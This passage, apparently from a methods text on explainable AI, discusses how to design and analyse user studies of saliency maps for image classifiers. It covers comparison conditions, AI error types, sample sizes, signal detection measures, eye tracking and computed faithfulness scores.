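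In the toy example of the striped bird, the crops for a concept could show whether the network relies on the stripe or the eye. Achtibat and colleagues got the same kind of information from their channel analysis, which separated large irises from wrinkles in the same eye region.

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested their method on the three tasks of Colin and colleagues. On the husky-and-wolf task and the leaf task, people predicted the classifier's answers better with this method than with any of the ordinary maps or with ACE, an earlier method for finding concepts. A version that showed only the crops, without marking where the concepts were in each image, was also among the best on these two tasks. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing what the network responds to.

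The comparison groups' scores are identical to those that Colin and colleagues had published, so the researchers apparently compared new participants with people from the earlier experiments. This weakens the evidence, because some of the difference could come from who took part and when.

However, the concepts did not help with the foxes. People can learn that a network responds to the ears of both species and still not know why it mistook a particular red fox for a kit fox.

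*Explainable deep learning in bloodstain pattern analysis* reports the same difficulty with a network that classifies bloodstains. The network focused on the spatter, as it should, but could not always tell impact patterns from other kinds of spatter, a distinction that forensic analysts make. The researchers assessed the maps mainly by looking at them, so the study does not measure whether the maps helped anyone.

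When a saliency map marks the right area but the network's answer is still wrong, a distracting background is less likely to be the cause. The map does not show what the cause is, but a developer could look for it by changing one property of the stains at a time, such as their size or spacing, and seeing which change alters the answer.

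## Choosing the comparison conditions for a user study

The measured effect of a saliency map depends on what the comparison group receives. Suppose inspectors get 84% of their decisions right with AI advice and a map, 80% with AI advice alone, and 70% with no aid. Advice and a map together improve accuracy by 14 percentage points over no aid, but adding the map to the advice improves it by only 4. Müller found that saliency maps helped more often in studies with weak comparison conditions, and that strong alternatives almost always did better than the maps.

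The table extends the example to other conditions. All percentages are invented.

| What people receive | Correct (%) | What the comparison with advice plus map (84%) shows |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 70 | What advice and map add together |
| AI advice alone | 80 | What the map adds to the advice |
| Advice and a shifted map | 76 | How much the place of the highlight matters |
| Advice and bottom-up salience | 81 | Whether the map has to come from the classifier |
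| Advice and areas marked by people | 90 | How much a better-placed highlight could add |
| Advice and similar images | 83 | Whether another explanation works as well |
| Nobody decides, the AI works alone | 88 | Whether people with the map improve on the AI |

### What each condition can show

A group working without any aid shows how hard the task is. If they already get 98% right, a map can hardly improve their accuracy. This group also helps show whether the AI's advice is worth having, but it can't isolate the effect of the map, because the other group gets both the advice and the map.

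To isolate the effect of the map, researchers need to show both groups the same images, AI advice and confidence scores, with everything else on the screen unchanged. If only the group with maps sees a confidence score, the score could account for the whole difference between the groups. In AI-focused tasks, people must predict the AI's answer, so researchers often have to hide it during the test. Both groups can instead study the same examples and AI answers beforehand, with only one group seeing maps, as in the experiments by Colin and colleagues.

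A random map marks an arbitrary place. A shifted map is a real map moved to another part of the image, so it keeps the original's size, colour and soft edges, and people can't dismiss it for looking odd. In the example, people score 84% with the real map, 80% with advice alone and 76% with the shifted map. The real map helps by 4 points and the shifted map harms by 4, but researchers who left out the group with advice alone could mistake the full 8-point difference for a benefit of the real map.

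Guessing is an even weaker baseline, but people with saliency maps don't always beat it. Müller lists four studies that make this comparison, and in each, people performed at chance in at least one condition, such as with certain objects or attribution methods.

Maps of bottom-up salience mark the conspicuous parts of an image without using the classifier. If they help as much as the saliency map, the benefit doesn't come from explaining the classifier. This could happen when inspectors look for bright scratches on dark metal, where the most conspicuous spot is usually the scratch. A highlight would help the inspectors, but producing it wouldn't require an attribution method.

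Areas marked by people show how much a well-placed highlight could help. In the example, they add 10 points over advice alone, while the computed map adds 4, so better maps might be worth the work. Müller reports that Schuessler and Weiß (2019) found people classified image segments equally accurately whether the segments came from attribution methods or were chosen by people. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) made a similar comparison with highlighted words in a question-answering task, and included control groups without highlights. But human marks are a good standard only for image-focused tasks. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, people will mark the wolf, and their marks will mislead anyone who has to predict the classifier's answer.

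Of the 25 studies in Müller's review that compared saliency maps with extended maps or other types of explanation, 76% found the saliency maps inferior. Many of the researchers were introducing a new method and designed their study to bring out its strengths, so saliency maps might do better in a neutral test. It also helps to include a condition that combines saliency maps with the other explanation. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners received an AI's advice on chest X-rays with saliency maps, written explanations or both. The written explanations led to considerable overreliance, and adding the maps reduced it, an effect that testing each type only separately would not have shown.

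The AI working alone is the right comparison for deciding whether to involve a person at all. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists were right on 83.4% of examinations without AI and 90.7% with it. The AI alone was right on 74.8%, so the radiologists must have overruled many of its errors. A single measure of accuracy can hide such corrections. In *A Prospective Approach to Integration of AI Fracture Detection Software in Radiographs*, the AI alone detected slightly more fractures than unaided trainee radiologists (86.9% against 84.7%), but wrongly reported a fracture in 15.3% of the cases without one. With its help, the trainees detected 91.3% of fractures and wrongly reported a fracture in 2.6% of the cases without one. Neither result shows what the highlights contributed.

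### When advice and highlight arrive together

The three target detection studies that Müller excluded for mixing the effects of advice and maps all concerned fractures.

In a 2022 pilot study, seven doctors looked for spinal fractures in a small set of X-rays, a third of which the AI had misjudged. The doctors' accuracy improved significantly with AI support that included saliency maps, although they did not rate the maps as significantly useful. *Color Shadows 2* (Natali, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023) reports a "clear and positive impact" on radiologists' performance in the same task, but does not separate the results by type of support.

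The difficulty is that such a study measures only a sum. If $A$ is the effect of the advice and $M$ is what the map adds to it, the total effect is

$$T = A + M$$

If advice and a saliency map together raise performance by 8 points, the advice may have added all 8 and the map nothing, or the advice may have added 12 and the map lowered performance by 4. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate of the total gain more precise, but it wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

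A null effect is just as ambiguous when maps are tested together with other support. In *Let Me Think!*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) tested support meant to make readers of orthopaedic X-rays reconsider the AI's advice. It showed attribution maps and two similar cases in which the AI had given the same advice, once correctly and once wrongly. The support did not significantly improve accuracy. The maps may have had no effect, or they may have helped while the contradictory cases made readers doubt good advice.

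Commercial products combine advice and highlight by design. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* describes fracture software in a Danish hospital that draws a red box where it predicts a fracture. The box is both the advice and the highlight, and an image without a box means "no fracture". A hospital deciding whether to buy the software can compare readers with and without it. To learn whether showing the location matters, researchers would have to change the display so that some readers see only the word "fracture".

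Comparing two kinds of map doesn't show whether either is better than no map. In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) had physicians look for spinal fractures in 18 images, with maps from different layers of a network. Accuracy was higher with maps that marked small anatomical details than with maps that marked broad areas. This result is useful to a designer who has already decided to show a map, but the coarse maps might have been worse than no map.

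### Crossing AI correctness with the map

Researchers can cross AI correctness with the presence of a saliency map, so that people see both right and wrong advice, each with and without a map. Only 13.2% of the studies in Müller's review varied the AI's accuracy.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, show what an overall average can conceal. In their experiment, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations for the AI's recommendations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of the cases, the average change is

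$$4.3a - 4.6(1-a) = 8.9a - 4.6$$

If the AI is right 80% of the time, the average gain from explanations would be 2.5 points. If it is right half of the time, the average gain would be very close to zero. Two research teams could therefore disagree about whether explanations help even if their participants reacted in the same way. In AI-focused tasks, the pattern can be reversed. For example, Yang and colleagues found that maps helped people predict the AI's errors but not its correct answers.

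Researchers should show the same images with and without the map, using different people for each condition. A real AI tends to fail on difficult images, so if the two conditions use different images, a difference in difficulty can look like an effect of the map.

Comparing only correct and incorrect advice is not enough for target detection, because misses, false alarms and misplaced highlights can each mislead people differently. A study with only these two conditions will count misplaced highlights as AI successes. Müller notes that user studies of saliency maps have not usually separated misses from false alarms, although older research on visual cues suggests that they affect people very differently.

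The AI's error rate also matters, because people rely more on a system that is usually right. A study in which a fifth of the advice is wrong produces many trials with errors, but it tests how people use a mediocre system. If only 2% of the advice is wrong, each person sees two errors in 100 trials, and researchers need hundreds of people to measure how maps affect responses to those errors. Researchers can give one group the realistic error rate and another group a higher one, then check whether the harm per error changes. Within each group, the rate must be the same with and without maps. Otherwise, people may trust the AI less in one condition because it failed more often there.

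### Real or simulated AI

A real classifier and attribution method produce highlights with the shapes and errors that users will meet, but researchers can't control how many errors of each kind they get. A classifier that is right on 95% of 400 images makes only 20 errors. These might be 17 misses and 3 false alarms, with all 3 false alarms on blurred images.

Müller and colleagues simulated the AI in the chocolate experiments to avoid this problem. Simulation also lets researchers give one person correct advice and another wrong advice about the same image, so the difficulty of the image can't distort the comparison.

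When an experimenter scripts the AI's output, nobody can be sure it resembles a real network's. The experimenter may make the highlights too neat, or put wrong ones where no network would, which makes them easier for people to reject. Müller excluded simulated AI from the review because people find it hard to imitate neural networks. The drawback is that researchers who simulate the AI often have more training in running experiments.

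A compromise is to run a real classifier and attribution method on several thousand images, have experts sort the results into the five outcomes, and draw the required number from each. The highlights are then real, and the researchers control how many images each outcome has. Images for some outcomes are still harder than others, so every image also has to appear without its highlight. The researchers should also report how common each outcome was in the full collection, because the average effect in practice depends on it.

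### When better maps make no difference

Some researchers vary the quality of the map while keeping the advice the same, with inconsistent results. Müller reports that Ray and colleagues (2019) found that performance improved with maps that people rated highly and worsened with maps that had low ratings. In several other studies, including Chu and colleagues' study of age estimation, people performed about as well with bad maps as with good ones.

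Better maps can also lead people to accept wrong advice. Müller reports that Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) found that well-placed, easily interpretable maps led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. If the AI calls a wolf a husky and the map marks the animal's face, the map looks reasonable and doesn't reveal the error. A map that marked a tree might make people look again. A study of map quality therefore needs to pair wrong advice with both plausible and odd maps.

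Plausible maps don't always have this effect. In the mammography experiment with altered advice, heatmaps reduced the odds that radiologists would follow the wrong advice by 44%, as AuntMinnieEurope reports. But those heatmaps were for the AI's original answer, not the altered one.

When map quality has no effect, the task may never have needed the map. Let $b$ be the number of points that a good map adds to advice alone, and $h$ the number that a bad map takes away. The difference between the two maps is

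$$Q = b + h$$

If people already know where to look, or can't use the location, both numbers and $Q$ are zero. For example, someone who has to name a chair can ignore a highlight on the wall. The null effect is then due to the task and does not show that faithful maps are no better than unfaithful ones.

A study may also find no benefit because people didn't look at the maps, or because large differences between images hid a real effect. Müller suggests that the ambiguity of the images hid an effect in a study by Leemann and colleagues (2023). Including highlights drawn by people helps to distinguish these explanations. If even a perfect highlight adds nothing, improving the attribution method won't help either. A stronger check is to use the same highlights in a second task that clearly requires people to know where something is. If people benefit from them there, the highlights were visible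 and usable.

### An illustration with two bird tasks

The following design applies this check. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions.

The images are 240 photographs of two similar bird species that differ in their overall proportions. Some of the birds have a small pale spot, which can be anywhere on the body and is equally common in both species. One group of participants decides whether each bird has the spot. Another group has a short lesson on the two species, then names the species in each of the same photographs.

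Every participant completes three blocks of 80 photographs: one without aid, one with AI advice alone, and one with advice and highlights. The AI is simulated, and its advice is about the spot in one task and the species in the other. In both tasks, the advice is correct on the same photographs and the highlights are identical.

The table shows what each block contains. The last two columns give the predicted change in accuracy, in percentage points, when highlights accompany the advice. The outcome names refer to the search for the spot.

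| Outcome | Photographs per block | AI advice | Highlight in the third condition | Change, finding the spot | Change, naming the species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 32 | Right | On the spot | +15 | 0 |
| Misplaced highlight | 8 | Right | On plain plumage | −20 | 0 |
| False alarm | 8 | Wrong | On plain plumage | Open | 0 |
| Miss | 8 | Wrong | None | 0 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 24 | Right | None | 0 | 0 |

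The predictions follow from the four questions. A highlight should help viewers find the spot, because they don't know where it is and the answer is obvious once they look there. It should help less with judging a bird's proportions, which can't be marked in a single place. The prediction for false alarms is open, because the verification account implies that the highlight will help people reject them, but this doesn't follow from the four questions.

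The block also shows why misplaced highlights need their own row. Across the 40 photographs with a spot and correct advice, the average change would be

$$\frac{32 \times 15 - 8 \times 20}{40} = 8$$

A single figure for these 40 photographs would show a gain of 8 points and hide the loss of 20.

The main prediction is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the highlight differs between the tasks. Let $F$ be accuracy in finding the spot and $S$ accuracy in naming the species on the correct-detection photographs, with advice alone ($a$) or with a highlight as well ($h$). The predicted interaction is

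$$(F_h - F_a) - (S_h - S_a) = 15 - 0 = 15$$

Researchers should use a pilot study to adjust the difficulty so that people get about 75% of answers right in both tasks when they see the advice without the highlights. If people already named 98% of the species correctly, the highlights could barely improve their score, and the interaction between task and highlights would appear even if the account were wrong.

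### Who takes part, and how many

Laypeople are suitable participants for the bird tasks if the study excludes experienced birdwatchers. A hospital would need evidence from the kind of clinicians who read its images. Famiglini and colleagues rank studies with real practitioners above those with other participants, and tests at work above tests in the laboratory. A study can also compare participants with different expertise. The chest X-ray experiment with marked and unmarked advice included 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, according to AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

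In the bird design, each person works with all three kinds of aid, so differences in ability between people don't distort the comparison. However, one block can influence the next. Someone who has relied on highlights may search less carefully when they disappear, or may have learned to distrust the advice. Researchers should therefore use the six possible block orders equally often, and show each set of 80 photographs equally often with each kind of aid. They can also analyse the first block separately. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to measure effects when people use an algorithm repeatedly.

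Each person does only one of the tasks, because someone who has spent half an hour looking for pale spots might keep noticing them while naming species.

The number of participants depends on how much the effect of the highlight varies from person to person. At 75% correct on 32 photographs, luck alone gives the difference between two blocks a standard deviation of about 11 points. Suppose that people also really differ in how much the highlights help them, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Together this gives $\sigma = \sqrt{11^2 + 12^2} \approx 16$. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, each task needs

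$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

participants. For the predicted 15 points, this is only 18 per task. But predictions are often too optimistic, and planning for half the effect raises the number to 72 per task, or 144 in total. Detecting a 7.5-point benefit in the spot task alone would take 36 people, a quarter of that total. The requirement grows quickly if the highlights also help with naming. If they helped half as much there as in the search, the interaction would be half as large and the study would need four times as many people again.

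The misplaced highlights appear on only 8 photographs per block, so chance affects the results more and $\sigma$ rises to about 26. With 72 people per task, the study could still detect an interaction of about 12 points, well below the predicted 20. The calculation treats the photographs as fixed. To draw conclusions about other photographs of these birds, the analysis must also allow for differences between images.

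If the highlights improved naming as much as they improved the search for the spot, the result would count against the four questions. But the researchers should first compare how well people named photographs when the AI's advice was right and when it was wrong. If naming improved with right advice and got worse with wrong advice, the highlights had only made people agree with the AI more often.

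These highlights mark a spot that both species share, so a null effect in naming would not mean that highlights can never help people name birds. To test whether they can help, a study would need two species that differ in one small feature, such as the edge of the bill, and would need to highlight that feature.

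## Measuring performance and reading the results

The predictions for the two bird tasks were all about changes in accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. Accuracy is the obvious first measure because wrong decisions cost money or harm patients. But a single percentage combines errors that have different causes and doesn't show how people reached their answers.

### Finding more faults or just answering "faulty" more often

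An inspector can catch more faulty moulds by getting better at telling them from intact ones, or by answering "faulty" more readily. Suppose an inspector catches 69% of the faulty moulds and wrongly rejects 7% of the intact ones. With a new display, the inspector catches 84% and wrongly rejects 16%. If half of the moulds are faulty, accuracy rises from 81% to 84%, but the inspector may be no better at telling faulty moulds from intact ones.

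Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates the two explanations. Let $H$ be the share of faulty moulds that a person calls faulty, and $F$ the share of intact moulds that the person calls faulty. Textbooks call these the hit rate and the false alarm rate, but here "false alarm" always means an error by the AI. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well a person tells the two kinds of mould apart:

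$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The criterion, $c$, measures which answer the person leans towards:

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A positive $c$ means a preference for "okay", and a negative $c$ means a preference for "faulty". In the invented example, $d'$ is 2.0 with both displays while $c$ falls from 0.5 to 0, so the inspector has only become more willing to say "faulty".

The second chocolate experiment allows the same calculation with real data. What follows is arithmetic on the published group means and not part of the analysis by Müller and colleagues. $H$ combines correct detections, misplaced highlights and misses, and $F$ combines correct rejections and false alarms. Weighted by the number of trials of each kind, the shares with advice alone are:

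$$H = \frac{70 \times 0.673 + 15 \times 0.707 + 15 \times 0.569}{100} \approx 0.66$$

$$F = \frac{35 \times 0.028 + 15 \times 0.095}{50} \approx 0.048$$

| | Advice alone | Advice and boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty moulds called faulty ($H$) | 66% | 83% |
| Intact moulds called faulty ($F$) | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Criterion ($c$) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The boxes therefore did more than make people say "faulty" more often. People found more faults without rejecting more intact moulds, so $d'$ rose.

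This overall $d'$ still does not show the harm from misplaced boxes. We can measure that harm by comparing moulds that have misplaced boxes with moulds on which the AI raised a false alarm. In both cases the AI labels the mould faulty and any box surrounds an intact bar, but only the first kind of mould has a fault elsewhere. Without boxes, people told the two apart with a $d'$ of 1.9. With boxes, $d'$ fell to 1.4 and $c$ rose from 0.4 to 0.8, so people became less able to find the fault and more inclined to pass the mould. When correctly marked faults are compared with the same false alarms, boxes doubled $d'$ from 1.8 to 3.6.

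A study should calculate $d'$ for each person and then average the results, because $z$ is not linear and the $d'$ of a group's mean scores differs from the mean of its members' $d'$. When highlights are very effective, however, a person may find all 70 marked faults, which gives an $H$ of 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by counting half an error, which makes $H$ 69.5/70.

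### Two averages from the same data

With all trials pooled, the boxes in the second chocolate experiment cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, a highly significant difference. When Müller and colleagues weighted the five outcomes equally, the error rate was 23.5% without boxes and 23.2% with them, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.84). The boxes therefore appear either to halve errors or to have no effect, depending on which comparison is used.

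Both averages have the form

$$\text{average error} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the error rate for outcome $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Pooling weights each outcome by how often it occurred. It answers the question of whether people made fewer errors with this system, given this mix of moulds and AI errors. Equal weights answer the question of whether the boxes helped on average across the kinds of outcome, however common each kind was. They describe the errors people would make with a system whose advice and highlights were both right on only 40% of the moulds, which nobody would install. But equal weights are the default in the analysis of variance, the most common statistical test for such designs, so a paper may report "no main effect" of a map that prevented many errors.

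A factory needs weights that match its own production. Suppose only one mould in 100 is faulty, and the AI and inspectors otherwise behave as they did in the experiment. The table compares this case with the other two.

| Weights | Errors with advice alone (%) | Errors with advice and boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| Equal for all five outcomes | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| One mould in 100 faulty | 5.1 | 3.7 |

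In the factory, almost 90% of the improvement would come from fewer errors on intact moulds. The experiment found no significant effect of the boxes on those errors, so the estimate would depend mostly on the least certain results. The new weights still show which of the five outcomes a factory would have to measure more precisely before buying the system.

### Response time

Response time measures how much work a map saves, and it can reveal a benefit when people make too few errors for accuracy to improve. In the second chocolate experiment, boxes cut the average time per mould from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. But people can also save time by searching less thoroughly, so faster answers are a benefit only if errors do not rise.

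Response times also depend on how researchers measure them. Müller and colleagues measured time from when the mould appeared, which excluded the 1.5 seconds when participants saw the AI advice. This doesn't affect a comparison of advice with and without boxes, but it would make inspectors with AI advice look too fast in a comparison with unaided inspectors. The researchers also excluded trials in which people ran out of time, about 4% of the data. If people run out of time more often in one condition, excluding those trials removes its slowest responses and makes it look faster than it was. Researchers should therefore report time-outs for each condition.

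### Agreement, trust and preference

Agreement with the AI shows how much people rely on it, but only if researchers report it separately for correct and incorrect advice. Even then, the figures can overstate the AI's influence, because a person who agrees with incorrect advice may have already made the same mistake independently. To measure influence, researchers need either a comparison group that gets no advice or an initial answer from each person before the advice appears.

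Instead of measuring performance, many studies ask people how much they trust the AI or which explanation they prefer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such ratings predict performance. It used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The explanations either showed four plates that the AI had identified as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised, so neither kind was a saliency map.

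In the first experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content of meals and predicted what the AI would decide, a proxy task for the decision people would make in practice. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 had the AI's advice alone, and 65 had advice with two kinds of explanation, each for half of the meals.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
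|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the AI* | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by (%) | 62 | 38 |
| Correct predictions (%) | 64 | 64 |
| *Judging the meal* | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by (%) | 37 | 63 |
| Correct when the AI was right (%) | 78 | 81 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (%) | 63 | 48 |

When people judged the meals, they preferred the ingredient lists to the similar plates and trusted them more, but they accepted the AI's wrong advice 52% of the time with the lists and 37% with the plates. Choosing a display by user preference would therefore have led to more overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people followed the AI without checking the lists because checking them took more effort.

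People trusted the AI more with explanations than without (3.56 against 3.17), and they also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). Higher trust ratings matched better performance in this comparison, but when two explanations were compared, people did worse with the one that had the higher trust rating.

The evidence against proxy tasks is also less simple than the title suggests. People predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, so their predictions didn't reveal the difference in overreliance. But after the proxy task they preferred the similar plates, which also worked better in real decisions, though this match may have been a coincidence. The study does establish that the task can reverse people's ratings, so ratings from one task can't stand in for ratings from another.

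Asking people to think aloud may also change the result. When 11 further participants did so while judging the meals, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. The researchers suggest that thinking aloud made people pay more attention to the AI's explanations.

Müller included proxy tasks in the review because they can inform developers and people who check the safety of AI systems. Predicting a classifier's answers is close to the real job of a developer looking for its faults. The task becomes a proxy only when researchers use the result to claim that a saliency map will help a radiologist find tumours.

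Researchers still rely on ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps from networks trained in three different ways. They rated how much they agreed that a map gave enough information to understand the network's decision, and that the map made them trust the classification. These ratings measure whether participants felt they understood the network. Testing whether they were right would have required asking them to predict what the network does with new images.

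### Predictions and tests after training

Asking people to predict the AI's answers is a more demanding test of understanding than asking them for a rating, but people can score well by assuming that an accurate network is always right. Measuring sensitivity reveals this strategy. In their vehicle detection experiment, Qi and colleagues used $d'$ to measure how well people distinguished the vehicles that the AI would find from those it would miss. Someone who clicked on every vehicle would catch all the AI's successes but show no sensitivity. The same method doesn't work for the AI's false alarms, because a street scene has no fixed number of things that the AI could mistake for a car but doesn't.

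Average scores can also hide that only some people have understood. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. Each curve's class depended on whether it contained a particular peak or valley, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked this feature. The researchers used curves so that participants had to use the heatmap, because people can often recognise what a photograph shows without any explanation.

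Participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 curves with feedback, then for 20 test curves without it. With perfectly placed heatmaps, they averaged 69% correct in the test, compared with 50% for guessing. Few people scored near that average, as some scored very high and others stayed close to guessing. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 people in this group correctly named the peaks and valleys, while 31 named something else. Some of those 31 had predicted the AI's answers well. Researchers who want to know whether people can explain a classifier's fault to a colleague should therefore ask them to describe the fault as well as predict answers.

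The heatmaps stayed on the screen during this test, unlike in the leaf and butterfly experiments. They did not give away the answer, because they marked a place without showing whether it held a peak or a valley. A test with maps measures how well people use them, while a test without maps measures what people have learned from them. A null effect in one does not imply a null effect in the other. The appropriate test depends on whether people will always have the map or will later work without it, as a student might.

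### What eye movements can and cannot show

Eye tracking can help explain why accuracy changed. Dwell time is the total time a person's gaze rests on an area. A target fixation means the gaze landed on the target at least once. In the chocolate experiments, these measures showed that people shown misplaced boxes searched the rest of the mould less and looked at the fault less often.

When the AI missed a fault in the second experiment, people with the box system looked at the fault in 68.4% of trials but reported it in only 49.1%. In at least 19% of the trials, they looked at the fault and still passed the mould. They may have failed to notice it, or noticed it and judged it harmless.

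The size of the area that counts as the target also matters. Müller and colleagues counted any fixation within a square of 100 by 100 pixels, while the fault measured about 20 by 20, a 25th of that area. Some margin is needed because eye trackers are not perfectly precise and people can see a little to the side of where they look. But a wide margin also counts accidental glances, so any study that reports target fixations needs a baseline for how often these occur. Müller and colleagues obtained one by assigning invisible fault positions to the intact moulds and counting how often people looked at them.

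Long dwell times are just as ambiguous, since people may look at a highlight for a long time because it is informative or because it confuses them. Qi and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in how predictable people's eye movements were. Participants whose gaze became less predictable after training improved more at predicting the AI's false alarms, but their beliefs about how many of the AI's detections were correct became less accurate.

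### Why computed scores cannot replace participants

User studies are slow and expensive, so developers often evaluate saliency maps with formulas. To compute the deletion score, for example, they black out an image's pixels in order of importance on the map, most important first. If the network's confidence falls quickly, the map has marked pixels that mattered. For the insertion score, they start with a blurred image and restore the most important pixels first.

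Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared such scores with people's ratings and abilities. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to one of three attribution methods, all applied to a ResNet50 classifier. The methods were Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method whose maps mainly show edges) and LIME (which hides parts of the image and records how the output changes).

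For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three images with their saliency maps. They then estimated what percentage of images from that class the network would classify correctly, and judged whether it would classify each of six more images correctly. The table gives some of the results, with the participants' figures calculated from the Grad-CAM averages and the reported differences from Grad-CAM.

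| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for new images (%) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Share of the map on the object (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

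The ratings did not differ significantly between methods. People estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, and they predicted its results for new images significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME. But Guided Backpropagation had the best values on four of the seven computed scores, so someone choosing by those scores would have picked a different method from the one that helped people most. Kares and colleagues had expected Guided Backpropagation to do best on both ratings and abilities.

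The advantage of Grad-CAM was small, and part of it may come from the display. Participants saw the Grad-CAM colours over a clearly visible photograph, but the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the Guided Backpropagation maps. All groups also saw the original images above the maps, but people without a clear photograph behind the map had to match the two pictures in their heads. As no group worked without maps, the experiment can't show whether any of the three methods helped. An error rate of 37% is better than guessing, but if the network was right on, say, three quarters of the images, people would have been wrong only 25% of the time by assuming it was always right.

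Kares and colleagues also tested whether people did better on classes whose maps had better scores. Better deletion scores and a larger share of the map on the object were each associated with more accurate estimates for two of the three methods. For several other scores, people did worse when the score was better. With Grad-CAM and LIME, for instance, people did better when the maps changed more after slight changes to the image, which developers count as a weakness. These results come from only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not for other differences between classes. A few unusual classes could therefore have produced some of the associations.

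The scores depend on technical choices. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast MRI, lists how many pixels the test changes at a time, what it replaces them with, and whether it tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one. A ranking of maps can therefore reflect these settings as well as the quality of the maps.

Other scores measure how closely a map matches human gaze. For *HSI* (2022), Yang, Zheng and colleagues had 20 people view 160 images freely and later explain why each image fit its label. People concentrated on fewer features when they had to explain the label, so a map's score depends on what the viewers were asked to do. A map with a high score may still not be useful, because people may already look at the places it marks.

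Faithfulness still matters when people have to rely on the explanation. Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmaps on their curves to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the decisive feature, and participants correctly predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the AI's answers, respectively. A heatmap that was 70% correct was almost useless, and shifting it further made little difference. A developer who improved a map from 55% to 70% could therefore get a much better computed faithfulness score while barely helping users. The exact threshold probably depends on the task, since someone looking for a crack might still find it next to a slightly misplaced highlight. Participants' own ratings could not replace measuring their performance, because the two were related only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

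### A checklist for null results

A nonsignificant result can mean that a map makes no important difference or that the study was too imprecise to tell. To distinguish these cases, Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a loss of 10 percentage points would matter, then tested both whether there was a loss and whether they could rule out one that large.

Lowering the correctness of the heatmaps from 70% to 55% reduced accuracy by 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 7.0 to a gain of 3.2, which rules out a loss of 10 points. Lowering correctness from 100% to 85% reduced accuracy by 6.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7, so the result is compatible with both no loss and a serious one. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only the first result is evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

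The following questions help to find out why a study of saliency maps found no effect:

1. **Was it the wrong task for a map?** The four questions and a condition with highlights drawn by people help to find out. Researchers should also check that participants did the intended task. One person in the second chocolate experiment judged the AI instead of the chocolate, and the researchers had to replace them.
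2. **Was performance already at its ceiling?** With advice alone, people wrongly rejected only 2.8% of the intact moulds that the AI had called okay, so the box system could not have reduced these errors by more than 2.8 points. A task can also be too hard, if people fail to recognise the target even when they look straight at it.
3. **Was the map too weak?** It may have marked the wrong places, been too coarse or faint, or gone unnoticed. Researchers can compare the marked areas with the true location of the target and use eye tracking to check whether people looked there. The result then applies to this map and not to saliency maps in general.
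4. **Was the statistical power too low?** If the confidence interval includes a benefit that would be worth having, the study has not ruled that benefit out. The number of participants matters here, but so does the number of trials of each kind.
5. **Did opposite effects cancel out?** They did for the boxes on the chocolate moulds when all five outcomes had equal weight. Effects can also cancel out between people, as when prompts help weak readers of mammograms and harm strong ones. The results for each outcome and each group of readers will show this, provided that the researchers report them.
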